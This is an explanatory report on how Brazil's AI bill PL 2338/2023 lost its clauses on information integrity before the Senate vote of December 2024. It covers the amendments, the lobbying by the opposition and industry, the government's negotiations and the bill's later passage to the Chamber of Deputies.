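# The Lula government and Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 at the December 2024 Senate vote

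## The bill, the clauses removed and the vote

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill that sets general rules for the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed a heavily rewritten version on 10 December 2024. The government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva supported the bill. But in the two weeks before the vote, the senator in charge of the text removed several clauses on "information integrity", roughly the idea that people should be able to get reliable, diverse and accurate information. Secom, the communications secretariat within Lula's presidency, championed that idea.

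Shortly before the vote, the law firm Covington's briefing *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) described the bill as a priority for both the government and the leaders of Congress. If adopted, the bill would be Brazil's first major law on the digital economy since the internet framework of 2014 and the data protection law of 2018.

### Origins and main actors

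The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had already passed an AI bill, PL 21/2020, which consisted mainly of principles and guidelines. The Senate wanted a more detailed bill. In 2022 its president set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement, and Pacheco based his bill on their work. In 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine his bill and several other AI bills.

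By its meeting of 28 November 2024, the committee had existed for 470 days and had extended its deadline five times, according to the meeting's transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). It had also dealt with 149 amendments and received more than 2,000 pages of outside contributions.

Those figures came from Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, who drafts the text put to the vote and accepts or rejects amendments to it. Gomes belongs to the Liberal Party (PL), the largest opposition party and the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The government therefore had to negotiate its AI bill with an opposition senator, which it did mainly through its leaders, the legislators who speak and bargain for the executive in Congress. Jaques Wagner was its leader in the Senate, and Randolfe Rodrigues was its leader in the joint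 Congress of both houses, a post Gomes had held under Bolsonaro. Both men belong to Lula's Workers' Party (PT).

The Secretariat of Social Communication (Secom) handles the presidency's publicity and the executive's policy on digital platforms. João Brant, who headed its digital policy department, spoke at an October 2023 committee hearing on AI in elections and the spread of information, according to the Senate's official log of the bill (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Another Secom official, Samara Castro, spoke at a July 2024 hearing on the duties of AI companies.

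### How the bill regulates AI

The bill sets obligations for AI systems according to their risk. The adopted text, which Brazil's National Congress (2024) issued in revised form on 19 December, gives everyone affected by an AI system some basic rights, such as the right to know that they are dealing with a machine. The bill also defines two higher tiers of risk.

Article 13 bans systems of "excessive risk", including those that induce people to harm themselves or others, autonomous weapons, abusive social scoring by the state, and systems that help produce child sexual abuse material. The article also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations and searches for missing people.

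Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which remain legal but carry extra duties. It lists twelve, including systems for hiring, university admissions, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and border control. Developers and users of these systems must test them, keep records, take measures against discriminatory bias and assess their impact on fundamental rights. The people affected can demand an explanation of a decision, challenge it and ask for a human review. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to R$50 million per violation, with a ceiling of 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

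The bill lets the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) add to the list of high-risk AI systems. The SIA is a network of regulators rather than a new agency. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) coordinates it and issues general rules, while existing regulators write the specific rules for their own sectors. The ANPD also regulates AI in sectors that have no regulator.

### The definition of information integrity

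Pacheco's original bill did not use the term "information integrity". The English version in the legislative archive AGORA, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), lists ten founding principles, the closest of which is access to information and education. None of its fourteen high-risk uses concerns online content. The term entered the bill later, while the committee was rewriting it.

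Article 4 of the adopted text defines information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information and knowledge available in time to promote freedom of expression. The definition describes the information environment as a whole. It does not set a test for whether a particular post or article is true, or give any authority the power to remove one.

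Brant's presentation on the bill, *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, sets out the concept of information integrity used by the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD: an ecosystem in which reliable and accurate information is available to all, so that people can take part in public life, make informed decisions and exercise their rights. The Brazilian definition adds diversity and timeliness, but its stated purpose is narrower, mentioning only freedom of expression.

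A definition creates duties only through the clauses that use the defined term, and most of the changes between 28 November and 10 December were to those clauses.

### The text before and after

| Article | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Information integrity as a founding principle | Kept |
| 4 | Definition of information integrity | Kept |
| 14 | AI in internet applications listed as high-risk | Removed |
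| 15 | Risk to information integrity as a ground for adding high-risk systems | Removed |
| 31 | Developers' duty to mitigate such risks before release | Removed |
| 42 | Reporting of serious incidents, including those affecting information integrity | Kept |
| 77 | Rules on online content only through specific legislation | Added |

The first deletion removed an entry from the high-risk list in article 14. In the November text, this entry covered the AI that internet applications use to curate, recommend and distribute content, including the systems that decide what people see on social networks. Gomes told the committee on 5 December that the wording was too generic and could threaten freedom of expression (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). He accepted, in whole or in part, three amendments from opposition senators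 that struck the entry out, and rejected two that would have kept or reworked it. He also rejected a narrower proposal by Rogério Carvalho of the PT to cover the large-scale distribution or amplification of content by services open to minors or affecting their rights.

Article 15 governs future additions to the list. The SIA may classify a new use as high-risk if it meets at least one of a set of criteria. In November one of these was risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. Gomes removed the whole criterion, so the SIA lost the democratic process and pluralism as grounds along with information integrity. Ten criteria remain, among them discrimination, harm to vulnerable groups and systemic damage, for instance to cybersecurity. (In the committee Gomes referred to the deletion of "item X" of the article. The adopted article has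 an item X too, but it concerns harm to children and adolescents.)

The revised text drops article 31, and its numbering jumps from 30 to 32. The article had required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to mitigate risks to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information before releasing a system. Article 30 still covers part of this. It requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk" to document their tests for reasonably foreseeable risks before a commercial release. But the bill defines systemic risk by its impact on fundamental rights in general, without mentioning information integrity.

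The references to information integrity that remain in the bill are less demanding. Article 2 still lists it among the foundations of AI in Brazil and describes it as the protection and promotion of reliable, accurate and consistent information. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, reported that the rapporteur had kept both this principle and the definition. They can guide a court or regulator in interpreting the rest of the law, but a company cannot breach them as it can breach a duty to test or report.

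Article 42 contains the only duty on AI companies that still mentions information integrity. They must report serious security incidents, and serious violations of fundamental rights, information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process, to the regulator of their sector. Marcos Rogério, a PL senator, had also proposed an amendment on this subject, but Gomes rejected it, saying that the article dealt with reporting serious incidents. The obligation takes effect only once the regulator has set a deadline and criteria for what counts as serious.

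### The new article 77

The one addition also came from Marcos Rogério. Under his amendment, signed on 2 December, only specific legislation may regulate matters linked to the circulation of online content that could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI for that purpose (Rogério, 2024). Gomes told the committee that he accepted it to prevent readings of the law that would restrict freedom of expression.

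"Specific legislation" means a separate law that Congress would have to pass, so the ANPD and the sector regulators could not use their rule-making powers under the AI bill to regulate how platforms circulate content, at least where freedom of expression is at stake.

Article 77 goes further than the deletions. The high-risk list is open, and Gomes defended keeping it open so that regulators could respond to new uses. With the deletions alone, a regulator might still have tried to put recommendation systems back on the list under another criterion of article 15, for example by arguing that they damage the psychological integrity of adolescents. Under article 77, platforms have a strong argument that this decision belongs to Congress. The scope of the bar would probably depend on how courts read the words about affecting freedom of expression, since almost any rule on content could be said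 to affect it.

### From 28 November to the vote

The Senado Federal log makes it possible to date the changes fairly closely.

- 28 November: Gomes read out the new version in the committee, with the information integrity clauses still in it. He told the senators that information integrity was inseparable from freedom of expression exercised responsibly. Over the following days they submitted dozens of further amendments, including those of Marcos Rogério on 2 December.
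- 3 December: Gomes filed a revised report, and the committee postponed its meeting. The report already accepted the amendments against the high-risk entry for internet applications, so the deletions were probably in place by this date. The amendment that became article 77 was not yet among those accepted.
- 5 December: Gomes presented a further revision, now with article 77, and the committee approved it. Randolfe and Rogério Carvalho had asked for urgent treatment on the Senate floor. The Senate granted it the same day but put off the vote.
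- 10 December: The full Senate approved the bill. Gomes recommended rejecting all the remaining floor amendments, and the text changed only in a point of wording in article 44.

The committee approved the bill after a deal between the party groups, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). But Randolfe told the committee that the government side wanted to reopen two of the accepted amendments on the floor: number 153, which led to the deletions, and number 157, which became article 77. This is done through a highlight (*destaque*), a request to vote separately on one amendment or passage. By 10 December the PT, the PL and the Progressistas, a centre-right party, had each filed one on a different amendment. All three were withdrawn as part of an agreement before the vote.

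The Senate then held a symbolic vote, its usual practice when the parties have a deal. Such votes don't record each senator's choice, so there is no tally of votes in favour. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* named three senators who declared their opposition: Cleitinho and Hamilton Mourão, both of Republicanos, and Eduardo Girão of Novo. Magno Malta of the PL registered his opposition afterwards, and the official log lists all four. A second, supplementary round, which Senate procedure requires for a replacement text, ended without amendments or a further vote. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

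## The opposition and the technology industry: the case for removal

At the committee meeting of 5 December, Marcos Rogério, the leader of the opposition in the Senate, called AI regulation a necessity, as long as it did not hold the technology back, and described the rapporteur's text as largely balanced. But he had worked hard to get what he called the "core" of information integrity out of it. His reason, according to the Senado Federal transcript, was that the wording left room for every kind of interpretation and control.

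### Who decides what is reliable

The bill referred to protecting the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. Marcos Rogério asked who would have the power to decide which information had these qualities. He accepted that people who follow the technology would care about the question, but he thought that when the terms were applied to content, their meaning would depend on who interpreted them.

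He then said that Brazil had recently created a kind of "ministry of truth", a government body, which he did not name, with the power to judge what is information, what is disinformation and what is fake news. He feared that the bill would confirm what the executive had already begun. He also had the courts in mind, because the Supreme Court was then considering a case on the 2014 internet framework. In his view, only elected representatives could legitimately make rules in this area.

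Marcos Rogério gave a more legal version of the argument in his written justification for what became article 77, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024). The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that is part of Brazilian law, allows limits on expression only if a law sets them out clearly, they serve a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and they are necessary and proportionate. Relying mainly on the first condition, Rogério concluded that regulators should not be able to restrict speech through their own rules, particularly rules on the use of AI to moderate and recommend content.

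The November text gave him grounds for concern. To apply the criterion in article 15, a regulator in the SIA network would have had to decide what information integrity meant. Even supporters of the concept had not agreed on a definition. Rafael Zanatta, a director of the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, said that specialists did not all understand it the same way, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), an investigation by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo.

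Still, the phrase "ministry of truth" overstates what the clauses provided. They would have made companies test their systems and reduce risks, but they gave no official the power to declare a post false. The more plausible danger is that a platform facing large fines over a vaguely defined risk may suppress lawful posts to be safe. The treaty argument also does not justify article 77's demand for a separate law. None of the three tests requires one, and the AI bill would itself be a law passed by Congress, so a sufficiently clear clause in it could pass the first test.

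Humberto Costa, a PT senator, replied to the criticism before Marcos Rogério spoke. He called the disagreement artificial, saying the bill dealt with neither fake news nor its spread. He gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for an article and receives one containing unreliable information. He said that those who produce the system are responsible, not those who pass the article on, and that a person who has asked and paid for information should at least have a guarantee that it is sound.

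This is a good defence of the deleted article 31, which applied to developers of generative AI. It is a weaker defence of the high-risk entry on internet applications, because that entry covered recommending and distributing content, which is how fake news spreads. Costa's guarantee would also need a standard of accuracy, although it is easier to test a chatbot's factual answers than to judge political posts.

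Just before the vote, Carlos Viana of Podemos, the committee's president, declared on behalf of all its members that only those who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. He questioned the critics' motives but did not say who would decide what counts as information integrity. Minutes later, the committee approved the text without the disputed clauses.

### The four amendments

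On 2 December, senators filed the four amendments containing the changes, according to the log of Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3592, de 2023* (2023), a related bill that the committee examined together with PL 2338.

| Amendment | Author | Rapporteur's decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | Marcos Rogério | Accepted in part | Deleted the high-risk entry for internet applications, the information integrity criterion in article 15, and article 31 |
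| 157 | Marcos Rogério | Accepted | Added article 77 |
| 165 | Mecias de Jesus | Accepted | Deleted the high-risk entry |
| 183 | Izalci Lucas | Accepted | Deleted the high-risk entry |

Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, gave two reasons for accepting them. The first was that the high-risk entry's generic wording could have unwelcome effects on important sectors, including some connected with protecting fundamental rights. But vagueness alone does not explain his decision, because a vague entry can be redrafted, and he rejected two amendments that would have kept or changed it, 177 by Mecias de Jesus and 179 by Costa.

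His second reason, which he also gave for articles 15 and 31, was that freedom of expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that the bill must never be used to restrict it. But the criterion he deleted from article 15 also covered risks to freedom of expression, so regulators lost an explicit ground for acting against AI systems that threaten it.

The demand also predated December. On the Senate floor on 10 December, Gomes listed the earlier amendments on the high-risk entry, including number 121, which Marcos Rogério had filed in July (Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024)). Gomes had rejected it in his July report and again in November. André Fernandes of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, attributed the removal to pressure from the rapporteur's own Bolsonaro-aligned base. He told the news agency Agência Brasil,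 in a report that Brasil de Fato republished, that the removal was the deal that allowed the bill to advance.

### The 48-hour postponement

The committee was due to vote on 3 December. Its agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), shows that officials added Gomes's revised report at 12:40 and marked the meeting as postponed at 16:02. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação da inteligência* reports that senators from both the government and the opposition had objected to two points in the report, and that Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to respond. Viana ruled out further amendments and said the committee would vote on 5 December with or without consensus.

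The postponement gave the parties time to settle the dispute, but the deletions were probably already in the report of 3 December. Only amendment 157 was added to the list of accepted amendments after that, so the opposition also gained article 77 during the postponement.

The public record does not show how it achieved this. The meeting of 5 December lasted 78 minutes, and the transcript shows no break for negotiations. Marcos Rogério thanked Viana for his patience in the "more internal" talks, so the bargaining had evidently taken place elsewhere.

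### What the industry wanted

The large platforms and the opposition both wanted internet applications removed from the bill's high-risk list. The entry was the platforms' main concern, and they lobbied hard against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais no uso*. It would have put the algorithms that select and recommend posts and videos under the bill's strictest rules for AI it did not ban.

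The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which represents industrial companies of all kinds, had a different priority. It wanted a closed list of high-risk systems, so that regulators could act only on the uses that Congress had written into the law. This matters more to a manufacturer or a software supplier than the rules for social networks, because without one a regulator could impose new duties on a product after the company has invested in it. But a law with a closed list would age quickly. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who opposed the industry's demands, argued in Brasil de Fato that it would be outdated from birth.

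Valente and Martins also reported that the CNI wanted to remove protections for workers. It had largely succeeded before the dispute over information integrity peaked. By their account, the text of 28 November no longer contained most of these protections, including measures against mass dismissals and a right to human review of automated decisions about workers.

The third demand concerned copyright. The bill would give authors and artists rights over the use of their works to train AI systems, including a right to payment. In a joint note, the Brazilian Association of Software Companies (ABES) and other business groups warned that these requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", as Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. Many of the senators' amendments would have let companies train their models on online content without paying for it.

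Marcos Rogério opposed the copyright chapter for another reason. He told the committee that the rules belonged in Brazil's copyright law, since two special laws on the same subject could conflict. He said that he did not object to the chapter's substance and that creators' rights were being violated, and he offered to help pass a separate copyright bill urgently, alongside the AI bill. His proposal would still have helped the companies, at least for a time, because it would have taken the duty to pay out of the AI bill before another law had replaced it.

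Business was divided over the bill. On 5 December Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp for their support. He said the CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text and had also made recommendations.

### The evidence on lobbying

Some of the industry's lobbying was public. The log of the related bill shows that a government relations manager from Google Brasil and a consultant for the digital business association Camara-e.net spoke at a committee hearing in July 2024. A lawyer for the CNI spoke at another in September. The Ministry of Development, Industry and Trade confirmed to Núcleo that it had met the CNI, and said that the confederation had also taken its proposals to the Senate. The ministry said these proposals "were not fully accepted".

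On the day of the final vote, Eduardo Girão of Novo asked for another debate before the Senate decided. He proposed eleven business organisations as speakers, among them the CNI, ABES, Camara-e.net and the technology association Brasscom. Pacheco refused, pointing to 26 public hearings and a debate on the Senate floor in June. Gomes said that the Senate had already heard these organisations at least five times.

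In March 2024 a Brazilian delegation travelled to Washington and met American officials, think tanks and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*. Two senators from the delegation later filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some with identical wording. This suggests a common draft but does not show who wrote it. The trip is weak evidence about the four December amendments, because Senator Chico Rodrigues named none of the three senators who filed them when he told the committee who took part in what was probably the same visit.

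The more serious allegation is that technology companies write amendments for senators to file. People in and around the Senate anonymously told Núcleo that this was "common knowledge", but the outlet acknowledged that the practice was hard to trace through public information. Núcleo asked for the names of visitors to the Senate from 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, saying the names were personal information under the data protection law, although the Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests. The lists would have shown who was in the building during the final negotiations, but not who drafted the amendments.

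Critics of the industry had no doubt about its influence. On 3 December Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed the November text and called the mobilisation of powerful industry sectors extremely worrying. Reporters Without Borders blamed the removal on technology companies and far-right parties. The companies had the means to exert pressure. Núcleo later counted 75 government relations professionals working for 15 large technology companies in Brazil, a figure published in Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025). That figure measures the companies' general capacity rather than their work on this bill.

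The platforms' own reasons are harder to establish. Technology companies had openly opposed an earlier bill on fake news, PL 2630/2020, individually or jointly. Núcleo reported that on the AI bill they worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups. Before the vote planned for 3 December, Brasil de Fato named Google and Meta among the bill's opponents but quoted neither company.

### What they did not get

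The opposition removed only some of the bill's references to information integrity. Esperidião Amin of the Progressistas tried to delete the rest on the Senate floor with amendment 201, but Gomes rejected it because the committee had already decided to keep the principle and the definition. Gomes also rejected Costa's amendments 217 and 218, which would have restored the deleted clauses. In his speech of 5 December, Marcos Rogério said that the text he objected to was gone, but the phrase he had read out, about the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information, comes from the principle in article 2 and is still in the bill.

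Gomes rejected the closed list the CNI wanted. He wanted to leave room for new uses, and he argued that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses Congress had failed to foresee. That could hurt Brazilian industry itself. He made one concession, based on an amendment by Mecias de Jesus, which strengthened the regulators' duty to justify and account for any additions to the list.

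The copyright chapter also survived, with adjustments. Gomes accepted one copyright amendment in full and seven in part in the committee, then rejected six more on the floor. The chapter had support that information integrity lacked. Well-known musicians and actors campaigned for it, broadcasters backed the text, and even Marcos Rogério endorsed its aims. The PL had requested a separate vote on one of the rejected amendments, by Carlos Portinho, but withdrew the request under the agreement between the parties. Gomes told the Senate that nobody lost anything by withdrawing such requests, because the Chamber of Deputies could still change the text.

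## The government: the case for passing the bill without the clauses

Government senators had wanted to keep the clauses, so they also counted on the Chamber of Deputies to change the text. They argued that Brazil needed a first law on AI, that the bill kept the principle of information integrity and protected copyright, and that Congress could address the rest later.

Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in the joint Congress, briefly made this case to the press after the committee vote on 5 December. Brasil de Fato reported him as saying that the rapporteur had removed a "somewhat confused" (*meio confuso*) provision in order to build unity, and that removing it did not harm the principle of information integrity.

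Randolfe was playing down the change. He spoke of one provision, but Gomes had deleted three and added article 77. That same morning Randolfe had told the committee that he wanted to reopen the two amendments responsible for it, which makes little sense if the loss was harmless.

He was right that the principle in article 2 had survived intact. Even André Fernandes of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, who criticised the deal, thought the dilution might have no effect in the end because the principle remained. But the principle alone places no specific duty on companies.

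### A first law now

Humberto Costa of the PT told the committee that the report was balanced and seemed to be what "it was possible to build at this moment", according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024). He would have liked it to contain more. On the Senate floor five days later, he called the bill the best senators could present for now and said they could reopen the subject once they had seen how the law worked.

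Rogério Carvalho, also of the PT, compared the bill to embroidery because Gomes had had to work the demands of so many groups into one text. He told the Senate that no law in a new field is complete from the start, and that this one was a good and honest beginning. Randolfe thought Brazil could offer the world a model, and he wanted the full Senate to vote on the same day as the committee.

The argument is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly, and the committee had added an article 78, which requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. But the argument is weaker for the clauses at issue, because article 77 would keep regulators from filling the gap themselves as they gained experience. The government would have to win a new fight in Congress over the platforms.

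### The principle and copyright

Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil said talks with companies over the final text had taken longer because the government insisted on keeping the principle of information integrity in at least some sections, Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. In the committee, Randolfe presented the principle as a tool against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI.

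Some of the government's allies still spoke as if the bill did much more. On 10 December Zenaide Maia of the PSD, a centrist party, told the Senate to vote for it because, among other reasons, it would control disinformation and strengthen information integrity. But Teresa Leitão of the PT doubted that the bill's controls would be enough to prevent another 8 January, the day in 2023 when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the buildings of Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court.

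Government senators defended the bill's copyright provisions more warmly than any other part. Costa argued that every industry has to pay for its inputs, and that the main input of AI is what people have created. He called the protection of authors' rights the bill's most important advance. He also reminded colleagues with close ties to gospel singers and performers of *sertanejo*, Brazilian country music, that these artists lived off copyright too.

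Randolfe read the committee the names on a letter of support, including the musicians Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Milton Nascimento and the actress Fernanda Torres. After reading his report on 10 December, Gomes told the Senate that doctors, lawyers and academics needed the same protection as artists.

This gave the government a strong reason to accept a deal. The PL had asked for a separate vote on a copyright amendment, and a contested floor vote would have put the bill's copyright chapter at risk. Costa said he had heard there would be no separate votes, which he said would be very good because of copyright. In the same speech, he regretted that the bill did not clearly treat social networks as high-risk.

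### Who negotiated for the government

The clearest account of the government's role comes from Chico Rodrigues of the PSB, an allied party. He told the committee that Alexandre Padilha, the minister for institutional relations, had a way of coordinating, handing out responsibility and demanding results. He said Lula's government needed to deliver the approved bill to Brazilian society. He also thanked an aide named Vivian, who had constantly followed the work and suggested "accommodations and changes". He described Randolfe as a catalyst who had worked with the rapporteur to reach a conclusion.

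Gomes, from the opposition, confirmed that Padilha's ministry had been involved. On the Senate floor he thanked the executive "through the Secretariat of Institutional Relations", the ministry's official name. He later thanked Padilha, finance minister Fernando Haddad, justice minister Ricardo Lewandowski and Paulo Pimenta, who headed Secom. Brasil de Fato also reported that ministries had negotiated a new version of the bill with senators after lobbying and resistance on the right had stalled a committee vote. So the executive took part in the drafting as well as the final deal. But none of these accounts shows who agreed to give up the clauses, or when.

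Jaques Wagner's part is harder to establish. As the government's leader in the Senate, he was the person one would expect to make such a deal. The Senado Federal transcript of 10 December shows him beside Pacheco at the presiding table earlier in the session, when a senator appealed to him about cuts to a benefit for disabled and elderly people. He did not speak in the debate on the AI bill. Gomes did not mention Wagner in his long list of thanks, but he left out Randolfe too.

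Randolfe was on the list of speakers that day, but the Senate voted before his turn. When Pacheco called him afterwards, the transcript records only a pause, and Pacheco moved on to the next name. Neither of the government's two leaders therefore explained on the floor why the government had stopped fighting for the clauses. Of those who spoke, Costa and Carvalho came closest to explaining it.

### From a promised fight to a withdrawal

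On the morning of 5 December, the government side still seemed ready to contest the amendments. Randolfe told the committee that the government side would take amendments 153 and 157, which had produced the deletions and article 77, to the Senate floor. Costa also wanted a debate there. Carvalho sounded more relaxed. He said there was broad agreement to approve the bill in committee and the remaining differences were not large. Marcos Rogério, who had written both amendments, expected the dispute and said he did not mind it.

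Costa filed three amendments for the floor that day.

- Amendment 216 would have guaranteed human review when an automated system disciplines or dismisses a worker.
- Amendment 217 would have put internet applications back on the high-risk list.
- Amendment 218 would have restored article 31 and the information integrity criterion in article 15.

No one on the government side filed an amendment to remove article 77. Randolfe had named amendment 157 as one of the two he wanted to debate, but none of the floor amendments that Gomes later described concerned it. The government could still have requested a separate vote on the article, but did not.

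The Senate put off the vote until 10 December. When Gomes presented his report that day, he said the delay had come with an agreement to withdraw all the highlights. If so, the two sides had begun to settle within hours, or at most a few days, of Randolfe's announcement. But the agreement cannot have been entirely secure, because three parties still filed highlights on the day of the vote. During the debate, Carlos Portinho of the PL asked Gomes to confirm that everyone would withdraw, and withdrew his party's request only when Gomes said yes.

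Gomes recommended rejecting all three of Costa's amendments. He said the committee had already settled the questions raised by amendments 217 and 218. On 216, he argued that the bill already gave minimum guarantees and that the executive was the right place to develop policy on workers.

A highlight could still have forced the Senate to vote on 217 or 218. The PT used its only highlight for amendment 243, which Carvalho and others had filed that day. It concerned AI systems that pose risks to children, and its signers included Damares Alves of Republicanos, a conservative who had been a minister under Bolsonaro. The PT could hope for votes from the right on this subject.

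Even this amendment proved too controversial. Damares told the Senate that its supporters had been under a lot of pressure that day, and insisted that they wanted to protect children, not restrict any freedom. Her defence suggests that opponents saw the amendment as another attempt to regulate online content. Carvalho had already tried in committee to cover the amplification of content on services open to minors.

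According to Damares, the rapporteur and the party leaders rejected the amendment only because another bill, PL 2628, already covered children's online safety. That bill had passed the Senate and was waiting in the Chamber. She said she was sad about the decision but had come to understand it. When the presiding senator asked Carvalho about the highlight, he said it was withdrawn.

The government may have had little choice in the committee. The rapporteur came from the opposition, and the committee's president, Carlos Viana, had taken its side on this point. Viana told the Senate that when the bill threatened to bring in rules for social networks, he had suspended the session so that Gomes could take out the disputed passages, "because I agreed with them", meaning the critics. (His account does not quite fit the official log, which suggests that Gomes had accepted the deletions before the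 postponement on 3 December.)

It is less clear that the government would have lost on the floor, because senators never voted on the clauses. But a defeat would have hurt the government, and the timing was bad. Lula was in hospital after an operation to drain a haematoma in his head. A committee was due to take up the tax reform the next day, and the government's spending cuts were under attack. No senator linked these matters to the AI bill, but they gave the government good reason to avoid another dispute.

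### What each side gave up

The parties withdrew three highlights:

| Party | Amendment | Aim | What changed in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL | 229, by Carlos Portinho | Change the copyright rules | Nothing |
| PT | 243, by Rogério Carvalho and others | Address AI risks to children | Nothing |
| Progressistas | 239, by Esperidião Amin | Narrow the high-risk category and limit the regulators' powers | New wording in article 44 |

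The PL made a real concession by withdrawing, because this let the copyright chapter pass without a separate vote. Its senators had objected to the chapter for months, and Marcos Rogério had told the committee that he expected the Senate to revisit it on the floor. Amin joked that he had told the artists present that he had persuaded Portinho to withdraw.

It was easier for the PL to be generous, however, because it had already won on information integrity. The PT was giving up an attempt to regain what it had lost, and it had also lost on workers' rights. Costa had argued in committee that app workers sometimes lose their access without learning why, and that a hiring algorithm could be set to select only white candidates. He raised human review again on the floor before voting for a bill that did not guarantee it to workers in the way he wanted.

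Amin obtained the only change to the text. He compared the SIA to Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *1984*, and argued that under the constitution only the president could propose creating such a body. Gomes accepted the legal point. Article 44 of the committee's version established the SIA directly, whereas the Senate's version only authorises the executive to do so.

Gomes also promised to use some of Amin's suggestions on which systems should not count as high-risk, but before the vote the presiding senator announced only the change to article 44.

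The new wording helps the government by removing a ground for challenging the law in court and leaving the executive free to decide how to set up the network. But passing the bill would no longer be enough to create the SIA. Because the SIA has the power to classify more systems as high-risk, a later government that disliked the law could weaken the law by not setting it up.

### Differences between ministries

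The executive was divided on how strict the bill should be. Lula's government officially held that regulators should be able to add AI systems to the high-risk list as new uses appeared, Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. The development and industry ministry, MDIC, put more weight on legal certainty, arguing that Brazil needed more predictable rules to attract investment and develop its own AI.

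The two aims conflict because an open list leaves companies unsure of their future duties. MDIC's position was close to the CNI's, although the report does not say that the ministry asked outright for a closed list.

MDIC told the journalists that its meeting with the CNI had not led to any change, and that it had taken part in the debate only to improve the bill and serve the public interest. Gomes rejected both the ministry's proposals and the CNI's. Although he belonged to Bolsonaro's party, the rapporteur was defending the official position of Lula's government against the wishes of one of its ministries.

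The open list was a success for the government, but it did little for information integrity. Regulators can still add new uses in areas such as health or employment, though article 77 is an obstacle to adding the systems that recommend content on social networks.

### The second chance in the Chamber

Costa, Carvalho and Gomes all treated the Senate's text as a first version. The Chamber could amend it, and the Senate would then consider the changes. This made the concessions easier to accept but did not guarantee that the clauses would return. Zanatta pointed out in December 2024 that the deputies had said little about information integrity, so nobody could know what they would do.

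The Chamber's record was not encouraging. The Senate had passed PL 2630, the bill on fake news and social networks, in 2020, but it had still not become law. On the day of the AI vote, Alessandro Vieira, who wrote PL 2630, asked Pacheco to help overcome the Chamber's "inertia" on protecting children online. Any clause the deputies restored would also have to go back to the Senate, where the opposition had just forced its removal.

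The opposition could also use the second chance to challenge again the copyright chapter that the government had protected in the Senate. Izalci Lucas of the PL said after the vote that the bill could still be improved, and that companies would have serious problems if they had to pay for copyright retroactively.

Gomes had hoped the bill would return to the Senate in the first half of 2025, but the Chamber received it only in March, according to the Senate's official log. A special committee of the Chamber was still working on it in September 2025.

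By then Secom was making the case for information integrity to the deputies. In his slides for the special committee, Brant directly answered the objection that had prevailed in the Senate, arguing that strengthening information integrity meant protecting freedom of expression and access to information. He also cited a global declaration on information integrity, led by Canada and the Netherlands, which Brazil and 34 other countries had signed in 2023. Randolfe had told the press that the Senate had left the principle intact, but the title of Brant's presentation still referred to "challenges for information integrity" in the bill.

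## Secom's agenda and what the removal cost it

Brant had been promoting information integrity since at least 2023. His department at Secom works on platform regulation, media education and the finances of journalism. The local news site Itabira Online reported on a seminar in São Paulo in December 2023, where he said that the first national media education week had involved 403 activities in 24 of Brazil's 27 federal units. He said that the government aimed to train 300,000 teachers in the subject, and that Brazil had recently taken the debate on information integrity to the G20, the group of major economies, which it chaired in 2024.

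### Why Secom chose this concept

Part of the concept's appeal was tactical. Brant told the deputies at a September 2025 hearing that it let the government deal with digital problems "without falling into the trap of polarisation" (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, hearing transcript, 2025). He said emphasising disinformation would have made the conversation harder.

Information integrity starts with the supply of reliable information, unlike a policy against disinformation, which starts with false content and so needs someone to say what is false. For generative AI, Brant linked information integrity to the sources companies use to train their systems, the survival of the news organisations behind those sources, discrimination against vulnerable groups, and the use of AI for scams.

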